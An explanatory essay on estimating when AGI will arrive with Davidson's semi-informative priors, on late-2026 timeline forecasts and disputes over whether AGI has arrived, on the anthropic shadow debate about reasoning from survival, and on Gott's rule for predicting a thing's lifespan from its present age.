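The number of virtual successes and the start date matter less. Davidson prefers between half a virtual success and one, because values far outside that range make the estimate respond strangely to failure. For example, if the annual chance starts at 1/100 and a century passes without success, a tenth of a virtual success would lower the chance to 1/1100, which seems too large a drop, while ten virtual successes would lower it only to 1/110, which seems too small a drop.

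Starting the count in 2000, roughly when a computer with the processing power of a brain first became affordable, raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Counting every year since 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, cuts it to 0.22%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. If each year counts in proportion to its technological progress, the whole period before 1956 adds only about 139 trials, and the chance is 3.1%.

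### Counting research instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. The first-trial probability of 1/300 per year was meant for a typical field, and American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, 1% increases come about two and a half times as often, so each calendar year counts as about two and a half ordinary years. This gives the equivalent of about 159 failed one-year trials up to 2020 and 40 more trials by 2036, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 458/498, or 8%.

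Under a third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. Falling prices and rising budgets were likely to bring many such increases by 2036. Davidson considers one future in which the largest training run by then costs $100 million and another in which it costs $100 billion. He averages several models and arrives at a probability of 15%. Some of these models rest on speculative comparisons with the computation in a growing child's brain or in the whole of evolution.

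For the overall estimate, Davidson puts 30% of the initial weight on each definition of a trial and 10% on AGI being impossible, then adjusts the weights for the failures up to 2020. This gives an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More sceptical inputs give 1% by 2036, and more generous ones give 18%. Davidson reports choosing the weights by intuition. The range from 1% to 18% reflects inputs that Davidson found plausible, so it is not a statistical confidence interval.

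### Why decades of failure change so little

The rule for absence applies here too. How much 64 years without success should count against success in the next 16 depends on how likely success was in those years under each hypothesis. If the annual chance was 1/10, the probability of 64 failures in a row is about 0.1%, so the record practically rules out that rate. The probability is 53% if the annual chance was 1/100, and 94% if it was 1/1000. The record therefore favours 1/1000 over 1/100 by a likelihood ratio of less than two.

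The table compares the chance of success in the field's first 16 years with the chance in the 16 years after 2020. Both chances are calculated with one virtual success, and each year counts as one trial.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first 16 years | Chance from 2021 to 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
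| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The failure to build AGI so far should greatly lower the forecast of someone who began with Laplace's optimism, but barely change that of someone who always expected AGI to take centuries. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036. On this method, someone who gave arrival by 2036 a probability much lower than 5% must have based most of that scepticism on something other than the failure so far, such as a belief that AGI would have looked hundreds or thousands of years away even in 1956.

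The failure to build AGI so far is also weak evidence that it is impossible. Someone who started with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 if it is possible, would have raised the 20% to only 23% by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, they would have raised it to 67%. Davidson considers that result implausible and takes it as a reason to reject such high first-trial probabilities.

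All this assumes that people would have recorded any success, which may not be true if the technology kills its observers.

### Steps, judgements and visible progress

Engineers have to solve one problem before they can attempt the next, so the chance of completing a new machine is not the same every year, as the simple model assumes. Nobody in 1957 could have finished AGI by luck. Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic and tests how much it matters. In one alternative model, AGI needs several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. If the chance of AGI in the first century stays at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The estimate rises because success in the early decades becomes very unlikely, so more of the 25% falls in later ones. A model in which the steps must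 come in order behaves similarly, and after about 50 years its annual chance of AGI is within a factor of two of the simple model's.

This is a good reply to the charge that the result depends on the lottery picture. But these models use only the fact that AGI was unfinished in 2020, so they allow for the possibility that a single step remained. A forecaster with good reason to think that many independent steps remained could defend a lower probability. Davidson deliberately leaves out such judgements because people disagree so much about which steps are necessary.

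The complaint that the first-trial probability is a guess is harder to answer. Raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the calendar-year estimate from 1.5% to 8.9%, and Davidson says that someone could reasonably differ from any of the suggested values by a factor of three or more. The method does make the guess explicit. Two people who disagree about 2036 can use it to find out whether they differ on how hard AGI looked at the start, how fast research is growing, or when to start counting, though it can't tell them who is right.

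The most serious objection is that a yes-or-no record discards visible progress. A team that has built all but the last span of a bridge has the same record as a team that has not started. Davidson lists this among the method's weaknesses and thought in 2021 that it made the near-term estimates too high, because the best AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Five years later, the same omission makes them too low. With one-year trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, someone who only counted failures would have 70 by the end of 2026 and would estimate a 2.6% chance of AGI in the following ten years. No ability that AI systems gained after 2020 could have raised that estimate. Davidson meant it as a starting point for people to adjust as they learned more, and by 2026 the adjustment matters far more than the initial estimate.

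### Timelines in late 2026

Forecasters who follow the details of AI development now give much earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In three months, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI systems were completing longer programming tasks than expected. The yes-or-no record of whether the technology had been built changed only by the addition of three more months without success.

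A larger shift followed in November, when the evaluation group METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a large effect from AI a probability below 4%. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is roughly the event Davidson was forecasting, or a little beyond it.

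Tadepalli (2026) thinks in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people have reacted too strongly. METR's estimate concerns AI research, and progress in other kinds of work may depend on data that is slow to collect. Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up. Tadepalli had earlier shown that AI could account for the speed-up if it made researchers seven times faster. But when OpenAI asked its own researchers how much computing power or staff they would give up to keep the newest models, their answers implied a factor of about 1.3. These are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, but they are quite compatible with its arrival within a few years after that. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence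 by 2030, and that many sceptics remain.

Different definitions of AGI explain some of this disagreement, but Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on the definition.

### Has it already happened?

Every calculation above relies on the fact that AGI did not exist in 2020. People disagree about whether it exists now. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote a few days later that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

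Astra's results can support either side. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles given without instructions, it scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisation that runs the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark but 41.4% on AutomationBench. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours on tasks it completes half the time, but only 70 minutes if it must succeed 80% of the time.

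The same article sets out four definitions of AGI that no single test can cover. OpenAI defines it by economically valuable work, the researcher François Chollet by how efficiently a system learns, Google DeepMind by a profile of mental abilities, and Anthropic by speeding up research. Huxiu argues that this disagreement shows AGI has not arrived, because a real arrival would settle the matter. That conclusion does not follow, because people with different definitions could keep disagreeing however capable the machines became.

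Some would date the arrival of AGI before Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argues that AGI came with the first large language models because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Two researchers from the community that popularised the term disagree. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less data and computation, and Ben Goertzel finds that Astra still lacks a creative spark.

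Davidson's definition is stricter than Agüera y Arcas's. It requires software to perform virtually any cognitive task at human level and to cost no more than a human would, though several programs can share the work. According to AGI Society, a stronger internal model did the main part of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The two systems could count together under Davidson's definition, but the public results do not show that any set of programs can do virtually every cognitive task reliably and at human cost. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reaches a similar verdict and calls Astra "proto-AGI". It is therefore reasonable to keep counting failures on Davidson's definition, though with much less confidence than in 2020.

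Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel would have to confirm any announcement of AGI by OpenAI. Confirmation would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. In April 2026 the companies replaced that condition with a fixed end date of 2030. When a reporter asked Brockman whether "the AGI era" was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had any bearing on the agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept.

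For the six years from 2021 to 2026, Laplace's rule put the chance of AGI arriving at 8.5%, and the version with a first-trial probability of 1/300 put it at 1.6%. If AGI has arrived, that favours Laplace's rule by about 5 to 1, although the rule's assumption of a 50% chance in the first year would still have been a poor one in 1956. If AGI has not arrived, the six extra years without it favour the lower estimate by only 1.07 to 1.

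## What if the technology would have left nobody to observe it?

Some forecasts, such as Davidson's for AGI, count each year without a technology as a failed attempt. This assumes that someone would be around to notice a success. If the technology would kill everyone on the day it arrived, then in any year, every forecaster alive to check would find that it had not arrived. Some writers conclude that its absence is no evidence at all about how likely it was to arrive.

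In a made-up case, researchers have worked for 70 years on a machine that would kill everybody at once. A forecaster gives equal probability to two rates of arrival, a 1/50 chance each year and a 1/1,000 chance each year. The chance of getting through 70 years without the machine is 0.98⁷⁰, or 24%, at the faster rate and 0.999⁷⁰, or 93%, at the slower rate. If survival counts as evidence, it favours the slower rate by a likelihood ratio of 3.8. The probability of the faster rate then falls from 50% to 21%, and the chance that the machine arrives in the next ten years is 4.6%.

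A forecaster who takes being alive for granted asks instead how likely a living person is to find no machine. That probability is 100% under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and the faster rate keeps its 50% probability. The ten-year chance is then 9.6%, about twice what a ratio of 3.8 gives. Nobody would object to 3.8 if the machine were harmless, so the dispute is over whether its deadliness makes a difference.

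### The case for discounting survival

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who rely on the historical record will underestimate the risk of any disaster that could have prevented their existence. Their example is a volcanic eruption as large as Toba's in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which may have cut the human population to about 1,000. They set the chance of such an eruption in a million years, P, at 0.5 and the chance that humans survive one, Q, at 0.1.

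Imagine 1,000 planets like this. Over a million years, 500 have no eruption and 500 have one, but people survive on only 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and on 50 of them, or one in 11, people find an eruption in their past. In symbols,

P(past eruption, given survivors) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

The true chance of 1/2 is 5.5 times the survivors' estimate of 1/11, and Ćirković and colleagues use this ratio to measure how much survivors underestimate the risk. The ratio grows as eruptions become deadlier. If Q is zero, no survivor ever finds an eruption, however common eruptions are. Ćirković and colleagues write that for such events "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

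They make an exception for evidence that does not depend on the Earth's survival. For instance, astronomers can learn how often stars explode by watching other galaxies, and can use what they know about the Sun's neighbourhood to estimate the risk from passing black holes.

Ćirković and colleagues mainly criticize a well-known argument about the safety of particle colliders. Some physicists had asked whether a collider could set off vacuum decay, in which space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied in 1983 that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years with far more energy than any collider could produce, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues say this should provide no comfort, because nobody would have survived to observe a different outcome.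 They say the safety study for the Large Hadron Collider makes the same mistake.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for evidence that avoids the problem. Such evidence is easy to find for most cosmic disasters. If stray black holes often swallowed planets, some of the Earth's neighbours would probably be gone, but every planet from Mercury to Neptune has lasted 4.6 billion years. Evidence about vacuum decay is harder to find because nobody could see it coming, so they used the date of the Earth's formation.

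Let τ be the average wait for vacuum decay in our region of space. The chance that the region is still intact at time t after the Big Bang is e^(−t/τ). Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied this chance by an estimate of how many habitable planets form at each time. If τ is short, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. But the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. The chance that an observer's planet formed that late or later is below 5% if τ is under 2.5 billion years, and below 0.1% if τ is under 1.1 billion. They conclude that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. A report for the Brookhaven collider suggested that nature produces dangerous collisions at least a thousand times as often as colliders do, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the yearly risk from colliders at no more than one in a trillion.

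Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, points out that the method works only if the danger existed before the planet formed. If the risk starts when the planet does, as with asteroid impacts, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the risk. Vacuum decay is one of the few disasters that meet this condition. Kent also doubts the factor of a thousand, because the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions support only a factor of ten, and disputes that one in a trillion is reassuringly small when the loss would include all future generations.

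Some researchers trust the record more. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated an upper bound on the yearly rate of extinction from natural causes, using only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate is μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). Compared with a negligible rate, a rate of 1 in 87,000 makes 200,000 years of survival a tenth as likely, and a rate of 1 in 14,000 makes it a millionth as likely. They therefore call rates above 1 in 87,000 unlikely and rates above 1 in 14,000 almost impossible.

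Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested whether a selection effect could undermine this result. Early humans could not date fossils, so perhaps only a species with a long past can estimate its extinction rate from them. The researchers used four models of the change from early humans to scientific observers. If the change happens by chance in a single step, the upper bounds on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the step. This is because, where extinction is frequent, the few species that become observers do so unusually fast, and so find a short past. For example, if extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and the step takes a million years on average, the species that survive to become observers do so after about 1,000 years. Our past of 200,000 years is therefore still good evidence of a low extinction rate.

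The bound fails only if becoming an observer takes a fixed or nearly fixed time. If it always takes 200,000 years, every observer finds at least 200,000 years of survival, and on their analysis that past is no evidence about the extinction rate. They reject this model as implausible because biological and cultural change always involves some luck.

### The volcano, the dog and the Martian

Thomas argues that the record needs no correction for the anthropic shadow, even in the fixed-time model. The argument starts with an ordinary coin and changes one thing at a time.

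Jacob tosses a coin many times to estimate how often it lands heads. He should be confident that the chance of heads is close to the share of heads he has seen. A dog watching the tosses sometimes barks when it sees heads, with a known probability, but it happens to stay silent throughout. Its silence doesn't change Jacob's estimate, because once he knows the number of heads, the chance of silence depends only on that number and the dog. If the dog lets each head pass with probability q, the chance of silence after k heads is qᵏ, whether or not the coin is fair.

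The next case replaces heads with eruptions, and barks with eruptions that end all life on Earth. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies Earth's history. She finds that Earth has had eruptions at a certain frequency and that none of them ended all life. She is in Jacob's position, except that the eruptions affect how many people exist. Thomas does not think this difference should matter. When we know the chance of an event, we normally set our confidence to match it, without first asking how the event would change the world's population. Thomas expects some supporters of SSA to object here.

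The last step extends the argument to Jack, who lives on Earth at the same time as Jill but, unlike her, would not have existed if there had been a fatal eruption. Suppose the two share everything they know: how eruptions work, how many generations the Earth has had, how often the volcano has erupted, and that both of them exist. Each also knows which of the two they are. Whatever the chance of an eruption, a person with their shared knowledge is equally likely to be Jack or Jill, so learning which one they are is no evidence about volcanoes. If Jill should trust the eruption record, then Jack should too. He could not have seen a fatal eruption in his past, but that does not make his evidence different from hers.

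### Where the factor of 5.5 goes

Ćirković and colleagues correctly calculate that someone who already knows that the chance of an eruption is 1/2, and that people survived, should expect to find eruptions in only about 1/11 of past periods. But Jack has the opposite problem, because he knows how often eruptions occurred in the past and wants to work out the chance of one.

Suppose an observer knows that life survives one eruption in ten. He looks back over 11 generations and finds one eruption, which was not fatal. He then compares two hypotheses, one that the chance of an eruption is 1/2 per generation and the other that it is 1/11.

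| What Jack learns | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

The second row contains the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, one eruption in 11 generations is what we would expect if the chance were 1/2. But the calculation also has to include the first row, and survival for 11 generations would be very surprising if the chance were 1/2. The combined ratio is 72 to 1, exactly what Jacob would get from one head in 11 tosses. Thomas calls leaving out the first row a form of base-rate neglect, like judging a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

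A more general model in the paper by Ćirković and colleagues supports Thomas. It allows for many possible disasters and includes the probability that observers survive them. With their uniform prior, the model's most probable disaster rate is the uncorrected observed frequency, which is the number of recorded disasters divided by the number of occasions on which one could have happened.

Thomas finds the same omission in the other two estimates. In the fixed-time model, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ask what 200,000 years of survival adds once we know that humans lasted long enough to become observers. But if becoming observers takes 200,000 years, surviving that long is itself strong evidence against a high extinction rate. The likelihood of all the evidence is e^(−μt) times the chance that humans become observers within that time if they survive. The second factor does not depend on μ,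 so this likelihood gives the original bounds.

Tegmark and Bostrom take the existence of observers as given and use only the Earth's late formation as evidence. Thomas also counts as evidence that vacuum decay has not reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. At the same 5% threshold, τ is then at least 4.5 billion years, so Tegmark and Bostrom's precaution against the anthropic shadow had lowered their bound by almost half.

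If Thomas is right, Hut and Rees were entitled to count the Earth's survival as evidence. If cosmic rays destroyed planets like ours about once every 1.5 billion years, the Earth would have had only a 5% chance of lasting 4.5 billion years. Its survival therefore limits the natural rate of destruction, but a limit for colliders also depends on how much more often nature produces the dangerous collisions than colliders do, which is the part Kent questioned.

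### Choosing a policy before the danger

Several people had argued against the anthropic shadow on internet forums before Thomas. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a planet where each catastrophe has some chance of turning the sky permanently green, rather than causing extinction. People who still see a blue sky will on average have had fewer catastrophes than normal, but the blue sky is also evidence that catastrophes are rare. The two effects cancel, so people there can ignore the sky and estimate how often catastrophes happen by counting them.

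Crisford argues that survival can be evidence even when nobody would have been left to see the alternative. Suppose two guns look the same, but one fires 999 times in 1,000 when someone pulls the trigger and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. You must then play again, with either the same gun or the other one. Someone who thinks that survival is no evidence has no reason to prefer either. But people who plan to keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while people who plan to switch have about a 0.1% chance, because they are sure to face the dangerous gun once.

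King (2023), in *Anthropically Blind*, generalises the idea. A person facing a series of dangers can choose in advance how to form beliefs along the way. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero. Before each toss you state the probability of a one, and your friend Timmy gets more cookies the more accurate you are. If a one comes up, you die, but Timmy keeps the cookies. After seven zeros, someone who doesn't count their survival as evidence still gives a one on the next toss a probability of 25%. The policy that gets Timmy the most cookies is to say 1/258, which is also the answer from Bayes' theorem. King concludes that anyone who reasons with the anthropic shadow would choose beforehand to stop doing so.

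This works well for dangers that arise during the forecaster's lifetime. It is less decisive for disasters that would have prevented the forecaster from being born, because nobody can choose a policy before they exist. King admits to being less sure about these cases.

### What SSA and SIA imply

Neither of the two main principles for reasoning about one's own existence, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), supports the anthropic shadow in its usual form. Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too*, applies both to the Cold War. Suppose a nuclear crisis had either a 99% or a 10% chance of ending humanity, both equally likely at the outset, and that on a planet that survives, as many people live after the crisis as before it. If there is only one planet, both principles imply that people who find themselves after the crisis should favour the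 lower risk by 90 to 1, the ratio of the two chances of survival (90% and 1%).

With many planets, the principles can differ. In the discussion below the post, Taylor and a critic consider 100 inhabited planets, of which the crisis destroys 99 if the risk is high and 10 if it is low. SIA again gives 90 to 1 in favor of low risk. Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. If the class includes everybody, people living after the crisis make up 1/101 of it under high risk and 90/190 under low risk. If it includes only people living after the crisis, their share is 100% either way.

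| Principle, with 100 planets | Odds in favour of the lower risk |
|---|---|
| SIA | 90 to 1 |
| SSA, all observers | 48 to 1 |
| SSA, only observers who live after the crisis | 1 to 1 |

The last row is a true anthropic shadow. It requires many inhabited planets, so that somebody survives on either hypothesis, and a reference class restricted to people at the same stage of history. Crisford had found the same two conditions. Many planets may well have life, but the choice of reference class is hard to defend, and it is not clear which aliens would count as being at the same stage as us. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom, one of the shadow's inventors, says conclusions of this kind are scientifically respectable only if they hold under different reference classes, and Crisford points out that the shadow does not.

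In the example of the fatal machine, SIA gives the ordinary ratio of 3.8, because the number of people in the forecaster's position is proportional to the chance that humanity has survived this long. Under SSA, if the reference class is everyone who lives between the start of research and the machine's arrival, and an equal number of new people are born each year, the odds in favour of the slower rate after 70 years are about 0.94 to 1. This is close to the 1 to 1 odds of a forecaster who ignores survival.

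SSA does count survival as evidence for the slower rate. In the first year of research, the same reasoning would have given odds of only 0.09 to 1 in favour of that rate, because the first year is a more typical position in a short history than in a long one. Seventy years of survival then multiplied those odds by almost 11. The low starting odds come from the doomsday argument, according to which an early place in history is a sign that the future is short. Someone who rejects that argument has no reason to depart from 3.8.

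A commenter on Crisford's post defended the anthropic shadow, arguing that people should use only the probabilities that apply to those who still see a blue sky, but later withdrew the argument.

### Near misses and broken colliders

Nuclear war has seemed close several times since 1945. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of incoming American missiles and correctly judged that it was false. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, which casts doubt on the argument people sometimes make that coming through such incidents proves nothing because nobody would be here to discuss a war.

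Near misses correspond to the non-fatal eruptions in Thomas's example, except that we do not know how dangerous each one was. A long list of them suggests that crises are common and, if none led to war, that a typical crisis is less dangerous than it looks. Suppose there have been ten independent crises. The chance of getting through them all without war was about 0.1% if each had a 50% chance of leading to war, and about 60% if each had a 5% chance. The record therefore favours the lower figure by about 600 to 1. Even at 5% each, another ten crises would bring a 40% chance of war.

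These numbers assume that the ten incidents were similar and independent, an assumption historians can examine. One commenter on Taylor's post suggests that a closer look might reveal more safeguards than the popular accounts mention, or show that many officers would have acted as Petrov did. Such research is likely to improve an estimate more than any adjustment for the shadow.

Suppose a new particle collider breaks down every time someone tries to turn it on. Someone who takes survival for granted has to treat these failures as evidence that the collider would destroy the world if it worked. If it is deadly, living people are certain to find that it has failed every time, while repeated failures would be a strange coincidence if it were harmless.

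If a collider has a 10% chance of breaking down on each attempt, the chance of five breakdowns in a row is 1 in 100,000, whether the collider is deadly or harmless. The breakdowns are therefore no evidence of danger. Someone who ignores how unlikely survival would be with a deadly collider would treat the breakdowns as certain in that case, and wrongly conclude that the evidence favours a deadly collider by 100,000 to 1.

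King adds that if the coincidences went on too long to be luck, it would be sensible to conclude that something was preventing the collider from working. The cause could be sabotage or an "anthropic angel", King's term for any mechanism that protects people from death. Either would be a reason to expect more breakdowns. King compares this to a forgetful person who never loses their lucky hat. After enough narrow escapes, the owner should worry less about losing it.

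### Forecasting a setback for AI

Some people think that superintelligence would kill everyone soon after its arrival, which would make it a real example of the fatal machine. On Thomas's argument, we should still count the years without it in the same way, so Davidson's calculation for AGI needs no correction even if AGI would be deadly.

The years without AGI are also no evidence about whether it would be deadly. If a fatal version and a safe version have the same chance of arriving each year, both are equally likely to be absent today. We therefore can't conclude that AI is safe because it has not killed us yet, nor that the years without AGI are no evidence about when it will come because we would be dead if it had arrived.

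Other writers try to apply the shadow to the future. In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, the blogger akarlin (2025) argues that if advanced AI is close and very dangerous, something will have delayed it in most histories with many people in them. Akarlin concludes that we should expect a catastrophe short of extinction before the early 2030s that sets AI back by years or decades. The catastrophe could be bioterrorism linked to AI, which leads to a worldwide taboo, or a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Without considering the shadow, akarlin puts the chance of a war between the two countries by 2050 at between 10% and 50%, and thinks the shadow could raise it.

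Miller and Turchin call a similar possibility a "future anthropic shadow". They connect it with quantum immortality, the idea that people always find themselves in a branch of the quantum multiverse where they survive. They ask whether someone who accepts this idea could bet that AI will not cause a disaster, and whether a Taiwan war that slowed AI would be such a shadow.

Nobody has survived advanced AI yet, so the argument cannot assume that we will. Most histories in which people survive may include a major setback, just as most people who live to 100 have never had a serious car crash. But a 30-year-old cannot use this to predict a future without crashes, because they don't know that they will live to 100. SIA does not help, because a doomed history and a lasting one contain the same number of people in our position today, and SSA favours the doomed one. The conclusion could follow if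 later generations created huge numbers of simulated people who believed that they were living in the 2020s, which the essay mentions as a possibility. But the argument would then depend on those simulations, and it would need separate evidence that anyone will make them.

The essay openly assumes that the shadow is valid for the sake of the hypothesis, so it does not answer the objections. Even if the shadow is valid, a short war might not be enough. Turchin commented on akarlin's essay that a five-year delay would add too few people to matter, and that the argument would need about a thousand years at roughly our present level of civilisation.

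### Dangers that have only just begun

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow but estimates that it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by only a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. The greater and more practical worry for anyone who relies on a safe past is what Turchin calls anthropic fragility. A catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts a balloon.

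If the risk is the same every year, a disaster is never overdue, and a long safe past is evidence that the risk is low. But if stress builds up over time, as it does in a geological fault, a place can be safe for a long time and then become very dangerous. Thomas's argument does not rule this out, because our survival is evidence only against hypotheses under which we would probably have died by now.

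The forecaster in the fatal machine example could add a third hypothesis, that the machine had no chance of arriving in the first 70 years but has a 1/50 chance each year from now on. Under this hypothesis, 70 years of survival was certain, while under the constant rate of 1/1,000 it was 93% likely. The record of survival therefore favours the more dangerous hypothesis, but only by 1.07 to 1. To choose between the two, the forecaster has to know something about the machine, such as what it still lacks and how fast researchers are supplying it.

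For the same reason, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bound to natural risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and say they can offer no similar guarantee for nuclear or biological warfare. Tegmark and Bostrom likewise exclude dangers that only become possible with new technology. Humans have survived 200,000 years of natural hazards such as volcanoes and asteroids, but that record doesn't include engineered viruses.

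## Can the present age of a technology predict how long it will last?

A forecaster can also use humanity's 200,000 years of survival more simply, as an age from which to predict how long the species has left. The same method applies to buildings, institutions and technologies. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, traces it to a holiday in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but the timing of his visit was unrelated to the wall's construction or demolition, so he reasoned that it fell at a random moment in the wall's lifetime.

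That gave Gott a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the lifetime. The future is three times as long as the past when the middle half begins, a quarter of the way through the lifetime, and a third as long as the past when it ends. He told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

He published the general rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the idea that one's own location is not special. Let r be the fraction of a thing's lifetime that has already passed. If r is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, it has a 95% chance of lying between 1/40 and 39/40. The future is 39 times as long as the past at the first limit and 1/39 as long at the second, so

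past / 39 < future < 39 × past, with 95% probability

More generally, the future is at least Y times as long as the past whenever r is no more than 1/(1 + Y), so

P(future is at least Y times the past) = 1 / (1 + Y)

With Y = 1 the probability is 1/2, so the median future equals the past.

For the human species, the rule gives a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Human spaceflight was 32 years old in 1993, so the rule gave it a 95% chance of lasting between 10 months and 1,248 more years. In 2009, in a passage quoted by the website Centauri Dreams, Gott put the chance that it would end within another 48 years at 50%, and urged people to settle Mars while they still could. Human spaceflight is now 65 years old. In 1993 the rule gave it a 49% chance of lasting this long, so its survival is only weak evidence about whether the rule works.

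### How the observer came to look

The rule depends on an observation selection effect. A visitor can see the wall only while it stands. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, therefore applies the rule to a thing's "period of observability", which ends when the thing disappears or nobody is left to observe it. The rule also requires that the thing's age did not influence when the observer looked. Gott would not use it at a wedding, because guests attend to see the marriage begin.

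This rules out many forecasts about new inventions. If a company launches a headset and a journalist reviews it 30 days later because it is new, the rule gives an even chance that the company will withdraw it within another 30 days. But the journalist would have reviewed it on day 30 whether such headsets last one year or 40, so the headset's age is no evidence of how long it will last.

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), the philosophers Monton and Kierland made this point with geysers. If a bus takes a tourist to see a geyser start, the tourist learns nothing about how long it will last from seeing that it is only a few minutes old. They argue that a tourist who passes a geyser at random and finds that it has just started does have evidence that geysers are short-lived. The headset's first 30 days would be 8% of a one-year life and 0.2% of a 40-year life. If the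 journalist had come across it at a random point in its life, its age would favour the shorter life by 40 to 1.

Forecasters rarely make their forecasts at random points in a technology's life. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that people ask how long spaceflight will last mainly while it is young and not yet essential. If so, most people who ask do so near the start of spaceflight's lifetime, and the chance that it is already in the second half is well below 50%.

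### Plays, world leaders and old dogs

On the day his 1993 paper appeared, Gott listed the 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within the 95% range given by Gott's rule. Gott also checked the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. Assuming nobody stays in office past the age of 100, the rule had been right about 295 of them by 2003 and wrong about 17, with one undecided.

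These are real successes, but they do not show that the rule makes good predictions about particular plays or leaders. In a factory whose machines each last exactly ten years and are installed at a steady rate, about half the machines on any given day will have more of their life ahead than behind, as the rule predicts. Yet the rule gives a one-year-old machine an even chance of stopping within a year, when it will run for nine more, and a nine-year-old machine an even chance of running for nine more years, when it has only one left. Ord shows that this half-and-half split holds for any distribution of lifetimes, provided the forecaster samples every age in proportion. The estimates are too high as often as they are too low, but individual estimates can be far off.

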